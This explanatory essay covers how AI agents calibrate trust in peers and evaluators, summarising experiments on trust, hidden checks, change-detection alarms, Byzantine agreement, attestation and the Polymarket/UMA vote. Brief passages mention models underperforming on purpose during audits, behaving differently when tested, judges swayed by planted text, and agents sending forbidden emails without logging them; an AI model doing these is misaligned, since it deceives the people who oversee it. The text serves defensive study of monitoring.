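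Zhou and colleagues therefore split the task into two steps. First, the model sees only the history and picks the most trustworthy peer. Then it sees the new question, the peers' answers and its own pick from the first step. This makes the model less likely to overlook the history when a new answer is persuasive.

Most models were good at the first step, picking the reliable peer. On MMLU-Pro, four of the five models in this analysis did so more than 90% of the time, and Qwen 3-8B 82% to 87% of the time. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the larger models scored 85% to 92.5%, but the two small Qwen models scored only 40% to 52.5%, even after training for this task. Guessing would give 25%. There were only 40 test questions, so a result of 40% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 55%.

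In the published example, the history includes the peers' answers but not whether they were right. The model has to work that out itself, so it can judge its peers only on questions that it can largely answer. This probably explains the difference between the two benchmarks. An agent that can look up the results of old questions should have a much easier task.

#### Following the adviser it picked

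These results from the same experiment show how well the models used their choice on 90 MMLU-Pro questions when the peers gave answers without reasons. Of the five models, only the two Qwen models were trained for the task.

| Model | Accuracy without peers | Picked the reliable peer | Accuracy with peers | Accuracy when the reliable peer was suddenly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0% | 96.7% | 82.2% | 63.3% |
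| Qwen 3-8B | 71.1% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 93.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 98.9% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 66.7% |

The reliable peer was always right in the normal test, so a model that identified it could answer correctly by copying its answer. GPT-5-mini identified it 98.9% of the time but answered only 87.8% of the questions correctly, so on at least a tenth of the questions it identified the reliable peer and still gave a different answer. Gemini 3 Flash rarely made this mistake.

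The last column shows the harm from following a good record too closely. When the trusted peer first gave a wrong answer, Gemini 3 Flash lost 31 points and GPT-5-mini lost only 9. All five models did worse than they would have alone, though GPT-5-mini did worse by only one question. Noticing that a trusted source has changed is a separate problem.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) tested agents that negotiated repeatedly and carried trust scores from one game to the next. It computed the scores in three ways, one of which was beta reputation. The scores were accurate, but without guidance on how to use them, the agents did not do significantly better than agents that ignored trust.

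### How trust between AI agents forms and breaks

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures how much a model trusts others by what it will spend to check them, because trust is hard to judge from a model's words. Four agents in a game must find a four-part password, and each knows only the arithmetic puzzle for its own part. An agent can spend a coin to check another's puzzle, or it can volunteer a password. A wrong password kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game kills one agent at random.

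Three of the agents were copies of the model under test, and the fourth was a program that gave right or wrong answers on a fixed schedule. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that kept no memory between games. If the version with memory checked less, it had learned to trust its teammates.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | With memory, program always right | With memory, program wrong in the first game | Share of checks aimed at the program: without memory / after its mistake |
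|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% / 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% / 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% / 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% / 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% / 22% |

The four larger models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85% when the program was reliable, but Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. After one mistake in the first game, most models checked more than they would have otherwise, though Sonnet's total was the same either way. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed their extra checks at the one that made the mistake, which is sensible if the others have done nothing wrong. Opus checked all of them more.

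Chen also varied the timing of the mistakes. Beta reputation gives the same score for two failures whenever they happen, and a system that favours recent evidence would penalise later ones more. The models followed neither pattern. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the program when the mistakes came in games 1 and 2, compared with 24% when they came in games 1 and 5. The figures for Opus were 53% and 37%. Chen suggests that two failures in a row make the teammate look unreliable, whereas scattered ones don't. However, the figure for Opus was only 27% when the consecutive mistakes came in games 4 and 5. That average includes the three games before the mistakes, but a good first impression seems to have lowered the figure too.

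GPT-5.1 checked least and earned the most coins in all six scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked most and earned the least, and 99% of its deaths happened because nobody volunteered. These results don't show that agents should generally check less, because the rules penalize hesitation and the program never used its good record to mislead the agents. Each result also rests on only five or ten runs.

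### Choosing the right action

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) presents 324 scenarios in which the best amount of checking can be calculated exactly, which isn't possible in Chen's game. In each scenario, a model decides three times in a row whether to rely on a partner, test it, help it or do the work itself. The rules state how the partner behaves and the penalty for every action and mistake, so a program can work out which choice has the lowest expected penalty over the rest of the task.

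GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of the scenarios. The other six models ranged from 56.5% (Qwen3.8 27B) to 81.5% (Gemini 3.8 Flash).

These models may still have responded to the evidence despite their weaker results. Chu and Huang also wrote 36 pairs of histories, most of which called for different actions. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its choice within a pair exactly when it should have, but it chose the best action for both histories in only 86.1% of the pairs. In one pair, the cheapest course was to keep an ordinary contract after the partner succeeded and move to a performance contract after it failed. Sonnet 5 correctly chose more protection after the failure than after the success, but both of its contracts were more protective than necessary. It chose the performance contract after the success and an even more protective one after the failure.

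The models also bought too many tests. A test of an inspector is worth paying for only if some result would change what the agent does next. If the agent would hire him at any score above 0.7, and the worst possible result would lower his score from 0.95 to 0.85, even a free test is useless. The best choice in 32 scenarios was not to test, but Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Together, the models bought 108 needless tests, 61 of which would have been useless even if free because they could not have reduced later costs.

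Some models missed chances to learn from ordinary work. In one scenario, a planner can reserve the routes that two advisers suggest, or rely on one adviser. Reserving both costs slightly less at first (1.837 against 1.860), but the planner then learns only that at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, and the expected total cost falls from 9.282 to 8.681. Across 15 scenarios of this kind, Sol chose the more informative option in all 15, Sonnet 5 in one and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. Yet seven of these scenarios had a matching version with a paid audit, and Sonnet 5 bought the audit in all seven. It paid for information that was labelled as a test, but usually missed the chance to get the same information through how it divided the work.

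The clearest test of whether models act well on what they know about a partner comes from 24 scenarios in which Chu and Huang gave them exact probabilities for the partner's reliability. Most decisions were already right without the probabilities. With them, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones. Better reputation scores would therefore have helped these two models very little. Where the possible losses are known, an agent's developer can have ordinary software use the scores to calculate which action has the lowest expected loss, as Chu and Huang did to mark the answers, and leave the language model to supply the facts.

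## How can an agent notice that a tested evaluator has since been compromised?

The trial on 200 stripped roofs showed the housing company's agent how well its inspector judged those roofs last spring. Since then, he may have fallen into debt and started taking bribes from a roofer, or someone may have obtained his account password.

A trial also covers only the kinds of item it included. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes software that flags AI agents with more access than their task needs. The F1 score of one set of rules, which both misses and false alarms lower, ranged from 0.41 to 0.96 across six collections of test cases. In one collection, a rule that looked only at the order of the entries scored a perfect 1 because of how the collection had been built. Zhao warns that none of these results shows how the rules would perform in a new deployment.

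A further weakness of LLM judges is that text in the material they grade can sway them, so whoever writes the material may be able to influence the verdict without altering the judge. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. In either case, the test result does not describe the verdicts the agent receives, even though the judge is the same program that passed.

### Hidden checks

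A *hidden check* is an item with a known answer that the agent places among ordinary items, so that the evaluator can't tell which it is. For example, workmen open a roof, find rotten boards and close it up again, and the agent then sends the inspector there as if it were any other job. If an evaluator errs on a share *p* of items, the probability that *n* hidden checks expose at least one error is

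$$1-(1-p)^n$$

This is the calculation behind the rule of three, in reverse. An evaluator that recognises some of the checks will behave properly on those, which lowers *p*.

| Evaluator | Chance that 60 hidden checks expose it |
|---|---|
| Errs on 5% of items | 95% |
| Lies on 5%, but recognises half of the checks | 78% |
| Lies on 5%, but recognises nine checks in ten | 26% |
| Lies on 1 item in 1,000 | 6% |
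| Recognises every check | 0% |

An evaluator who lies about only 1 item in 1,000 is probably choosing which one, so the agent can focus its checks on the items most worth lying about. Suppose the inspector judges 1,000 roofs a year, ten of them on blocks of flats, and lies about one of those ten. If the agent has workmen open 60 of the 1,000 roofs at random, it has a 6% chance of opening the one he lied about. If they open six of the ten roofs on blocks of flats instead, the chance is 60%. To choose these checks, the agent needs to know which verdicts would be worth a bribe, but not who might be paying the inspector.

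The checks must also use cases that a compromised evaluator would judge wrongly. An inspector bribed by a roofer to approve bad roofs will still judge good roofs correctly, so the agent can't detect the bribe by planting good roofs.

Checks may be hard to hide. An inspector can notice disturbed tiles, or that no roofer is waiting to be paid, and an LLM judge may have seen the test item during training. The agent can get round this by waiting until the inspector has reported, then rechecking ordinary roofs chosen at random, much as engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. The inspector can't recognise a check that the agent hasn't chosen yet. This costs more than planting a few known roofs, and it works only where somebody can still find out the truth.

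### Noticing that the error rate has changed

One failed check is only weak evidence that an inspector has been compromised if he also makes honest mistakes. Suppose he wrongly approves 30% of bad roofs even when he is honest, so 60 checks on bad roofs should produce about 18 wrong approvals. If he then starts taking bribes on four out of every seven bad roofs and judges the rest as before, his rate of wrong approvals rises to 70%. The agent wants to notice this change quickly.

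An evaluator's overall record is a poor guide to whether it has recently been compromised. If it has wrongly approved 60 of 200 checks and then wrongly approves 7 of the next 10, its overall error rate rises only from 30% to about 32%.

A *cumulative-sum* alarm, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, reacts faster. After every check, the agent adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between "he has changed" and "he hasn't". For a wrong approval this is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and for a rejection it is ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85. The two are the same size, so in this example the agent can simply count up or down by one:

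$$S_n=\max(0,\;S_{n-1}+x_n),\qquad x_n=\begin{cases}+1&\text{if he approves the bad roof}\\-1&\text{if he rejects it}\end{cases}$$

It raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold. The total never goes below zero, because otherwise an inspector with a long honest record could lie for longer before setting off the alarm.

The agent has to choose the threshold. These are the average numbers of checks before an alarm, starting from a total of zero:

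| Threshold | Honest inspector (false alarm) | Takes bribes, approves 70% of bad roofs | Takes fewer bribes, approves 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 286 | 11 | 45 |
| 8 | 3,820 | 18 | 139 |

Raising the threshold by one point makes false alarms a bit more than twice as rare and delays the alarm for the greedy inspector by only two or three checks. That is a good tradeoff, but it is much worse for the inspector who takes fewer bribes. The delay is also counted in checks, and an inspector judges many other roofs between checks. If one bad roof in twenty is a check, then with a threshold of 5 the greedy inspector will judge about 210 bad roofs before the alarm and approve about 150 of them, compared with 64 for an honest inspector.

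An alarm shows only that errors have become more common, which may be because the inspector is ill or the new roofs are harder to judge than the old ones. So it makes sense to respond at first with a small, reversible step, such as holding the larger payments until a second inspector has looked. This kind of alarm also won't catch an inspector who lies only once, about the block of flats, because it goes off only after several errors.

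### Using several evaluators

A second and third inspector can protect the agent even against a single lie. If honest inspectors never erred, the agent could hire 2*f* + 1 inspectors and follow the majority, which would be right as long as no more than *f* of them had been bribed.

Because real inspectors make mistakes, a panel needs more of them to make up for one who has been bribed. Three honest inspectors who each reject 70% of bad roofs, with independent errors, will reject 78% of them by majority vote. If one of the three is bribed and always approves, the panel rejects a bad roof only when both of the others do, which happens 49% of the time. That is worse than the 70% a single honest inspector would reject. A panel with one bribed member needs seven members in total to do better than a single honest inspector, and it then rejects 74% of bad roofs.

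#### Why agreement needs more than a majority

So far the agent hears each inspector directly. The problem is harder when the members of a group must agree on one decision by sending each other messages. Engineers met this problem in computers that repeat a calculation on several processors in case one fails. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, described it as generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on whether to attack a city. They proved that with unsigned messages the group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to withstand *f* traitors.

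The same argument applies to roof inspections. Suppose a head inspector tells two deputies whether to pay a roofer, each deputy controls half of the money, and one of the three may have been bribed. Honest deputies must both do the same thing, and if the head inspector is honest, they must do what he said.

1. The head inspector honestly tells both deputies to pay. Deputy 2 is bought, and tells deputy 1 that his own instruction was to withhold. Deputy 1 has to pay, because the head inspector is honest.
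2. Now the head inspector is the bought one. He tells deputy 1 to pay and deputy 2 to withhold, and the deputies honestly compare notes.

Deputy 1 hears the same things in both cases, so he must pay in the second case too. By the same reasoning, deputy 2 must withhold whenever he hears "withhold" from the head inspector. So in the second case the two honest deputies act differently, and no rule can prevent it.

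A third deputy solves the problem. Each deputy tells the other two what he heard and then follows the majority of the three instructions. If one deputy lies, the other two still outnumber him. If the head inspector lies, all three deputies have the same list of instructions, so they reach the same result.

The impossibility for larger groups follows from the case of three. Suppose six people had a method that withstood two traitors. Three people could then use it to withstand one traitor by each playing two of the six parts, since the traitor would control only two parts. But three people cannot withstand one traitor, so no such method exists. Larger groups also need many more messages. With Lamport and colleagues' method, four members need 9 messages to withstand one traitor, seven need 156 to withstand two, and ten need 3,609 to withstand three.

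Unforgeable signatures remove the limit. Deputy 2 can no longer invent an instruction, and if the head inspector signs two contradictory instructions, the deputies can compare them, see that he is the traitor, and follow a rule fixed in advance, such as withholding the money.

All of this produces agreement, which doesn't ensure truth. Lamport and colleagues point out that if a faulty radar supplies meaningless readings, their method guarantees only that every processor uses the same meaningless reading.

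#### Counting owners

The number *f* is useful only if each evaluator has to be corrupted separately. Suppose each of three inspectors has a 5% chance of being bribed. If they work for themselves, the chance that at least two are bribed is 0.7%. If they all work for one firm, and a roofer has a 5% chance of corrupting all three by bribing the firm, that chance rises to 5%, and adding four more inspectors from the same firm doesn't lower it.

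Copies of one language model have the same problem, because a text that sways one copy will probably sway the others. Judges from different companies may be only a little better, since their errors are correlated too. To work out how many compromised judges its panel can withstand, an agent should count the separate things an attacker would have to corrupt, which may be owners, models or computers.

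### What attestation proves

Cryptography can help an agent detect that someone has swapped the evaluator or altered its reports. *Attestation* is cryptographic evidence of which program ran on which input, or of who signed a report. It often relies on a *hash*, a short fingerprint of a file that changes whenever the file does.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that links a safety test to the model that people later talk to. The system runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip signs a statement identifying the program it has loaded.

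1. The auditor loads the test program and questions in encrypted form, and the developer does the same with the model. Neither has to show the other anything.
2. The test runs. The chip then signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions to the score, and the statement goes into a public log.
3. When someone later sends the model a question, another sealed environment checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log, and it stops if it doesn't. The user gets a signed statement that links the question, the answer and the audit score.

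An agent using an LLM judge in this way would notice a swapped model at the first verdict, without hidden checks. A cumulative-sum alarm might take weeks to go off if the new model gave dishonest verdicts only occasionally.

A matching hash can't reveal that the judge was bad to begin with, or that the text it is grading has swayed it. Schnabl and colleagues mention a known concern that a model may underperform on purpose during the test, in which case a valid attestation would certify a misleading score. Similarly, an inspector's digital signature proves that the report was signed with his key, even if a roofer paid for the report.

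The hardware is also a weak point, because the user has to trust its manufacturer and researchers have found attacks on several such systems. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which signature to trust. However, the secret questions then leak if any one system fails.

The prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues also had to use a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B. A signed statement shows that the compressed version came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the compressed model scored 51.4% in the sealed environment, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on an ordinary graphics processor. Running the model in the sealed environment cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with $2.61 on a similar machine without the sealed environment and $0.12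 on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that suitable graphics processors could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

#### Records with gaps

A signed record can be genuine and still leave things out. Zhao describes an imaginary firm that claims a person approves every email its AI agent sends to outsiders. The agent's log has valid signatures, and each entry contains a hash of the one before, so changing an entry later would break the chain. But the log lists only three emails with attachments, while the firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing message must pass through, lists four.

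Zhao proves that signing a log cannot show that it is complete. If the agent sends a forbidden email and never logs it, the log looks the same as if the email had never been sent. Someone who reads only that log can never confirm that the agent sent no forbidden emails, though one clear violation in the log would disprove it. Zhao also cites an experiment from a 2026 preprint, *Hearsay*, in which researchers left out or invented entries 28 times. A hash chain kept by the agent's own software flagged none of these changes, while a log kept outside that software flagged them all.

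Who writes the record therefore matters more than how well it is protected from later editing. In *Verifiability-First Agents*, Gupta (2025) puts a layer of software between an AI agent and the outside world that signs a receipt for every external call. The signature protects the receipt from later editing, but an action that bypasses the layer leaves no receipt. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) would instead have the service receiving the call sign the receipt, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. A hacked agent can't forge these receipts because it never holds the signing keys.

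Figuera acknowledges several remaining problems. An agent that misbehaves without calling any service leaves no trace, a service may collude with whoever runs the agent, and the log may return only ten of twenty receipts. Signing adds only about 0.45 milliseconds of computing per call, so speed is not an obstacle. But services have little reason to take part, and none did as of mid-2026.

### The Polymarket vote of March 2025

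Polymarket lets people bet on future events. By late March 2025, they had bet $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before the end of the month. Polymarket normally leaves disputed bets to a service called UMA. At the time, anyone could propose an answer on UMA, and anyone else could challenge it. If an answer is challenged, the holders of UMA's digital tokens vote, and those with more tokens get more votes. Voters in the minority pay a penalty, so UMA in effect rewards voters for agreeing with each other.

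On March 25 the bet settled as "yes", although nobody had signed a deal. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* repeats an allegation that one large holder used three wallets to cast 5 million tokens, roughly 25% of the vote. CoinDesk's *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack* names a single wallet, BornTooLate.eth, which was one of the five largest. It had about 1.3 million tokens, or 6.5% of the vote if CryptoSlate's figures are right. It may have been one of the three wallets, but neither figure shows who owned them.

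Even 25% is not a majority, so if these figures are right, other holders must have voted "yes" too. Some may have believed "yes" was correct. Others may have expected the large holder to win and voted the same way to avoid the penalty, which is a known weakness of paying for agreement.

Whether anyone captured the vote remains disputed. UMA's supporters denied that it was an attack, according to cryptonewz (2025), and CoinDesk found no sign that the participants had made much money from it. But Polymarket conceded that the bet had settled too soon. It denied that this was a "market failure", refused refunds and promised clearer rules.

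Attestation could not have helped here. The votes were on a public blockchain, so anyone could check which wallet had voted and how.

#### What changed afterwards

In May 2025, UMA began showing voters Polymarket's clarifications of a bet's rules before they voted. In August, its token holders approved a larger change, which let Polymarket accept proposed answers only from a list of people with good records. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) lists the original requirements for joining as at least 20 proposals in three months, with more than 95% of them correct. The 37 accounts that qualified had made 96% of all proposals and been right 99.7% of the time, compared with 85.8% for everyone else.

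UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that wrong proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month of enforcement, compared with August. This is UMA's own comparison of two short periods, but the direction is as expected.

UMA then lowered the requirement to five proposals in six months with at least 95% correct, which brought the list to 177 accounts by November. It updates the list once a month. A proposer with exactly five proposals must get all five right, and someone who is right 85.8% of the time will do that nearly half the time. Under the old standard, the same person with exactly 20 proposals would have qualified only about one time in 20. A running average also responds slowly to a change. A proposer with 100 correct answers in the past six months can then get five wrong and stay on the list.

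The list might have prevented the premature proposal in March, and the clarifications might have changed some votes. But token holders still decide every challenged answer, and UMA doesn't stop them from voting on bets in which they have money. The Wall Street Journal analysed a year of votes, and Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* reported the results in 2026. The Journal found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputes, and that at least one voter had a stake in the bet in nearly one dispute in five. The foundation behind UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from traders who had lost money. Polymarket said only 0.2% of its bets reach a vote.

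Those few can involve large sums. By June 2026, a $345 million bet on peace with Iran was in dispute (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). A false verdict on it could be worth far more than one on the minerals deal, and the same kind of vote protects both. In July, a lawsuit alleged that the process is open to manipulation (Vigna, 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*).

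One voter, who goes by Scout, defended the arrangement to the Journal. A group that votes on behalf of other token holders had dismissed him over allegations of market manipulation, which he denied. He admitted that he routinely bet on the disputes he voted on, but said voters with nothing at stake spent "five minutes max" on research. He saw no good middle ground between traders with a conflict of interest and "morons" without one.

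He is probably right that people don't do careful work for nothing, but the new system in Gujarat got better work out of auditors without giving them a stake in the result.
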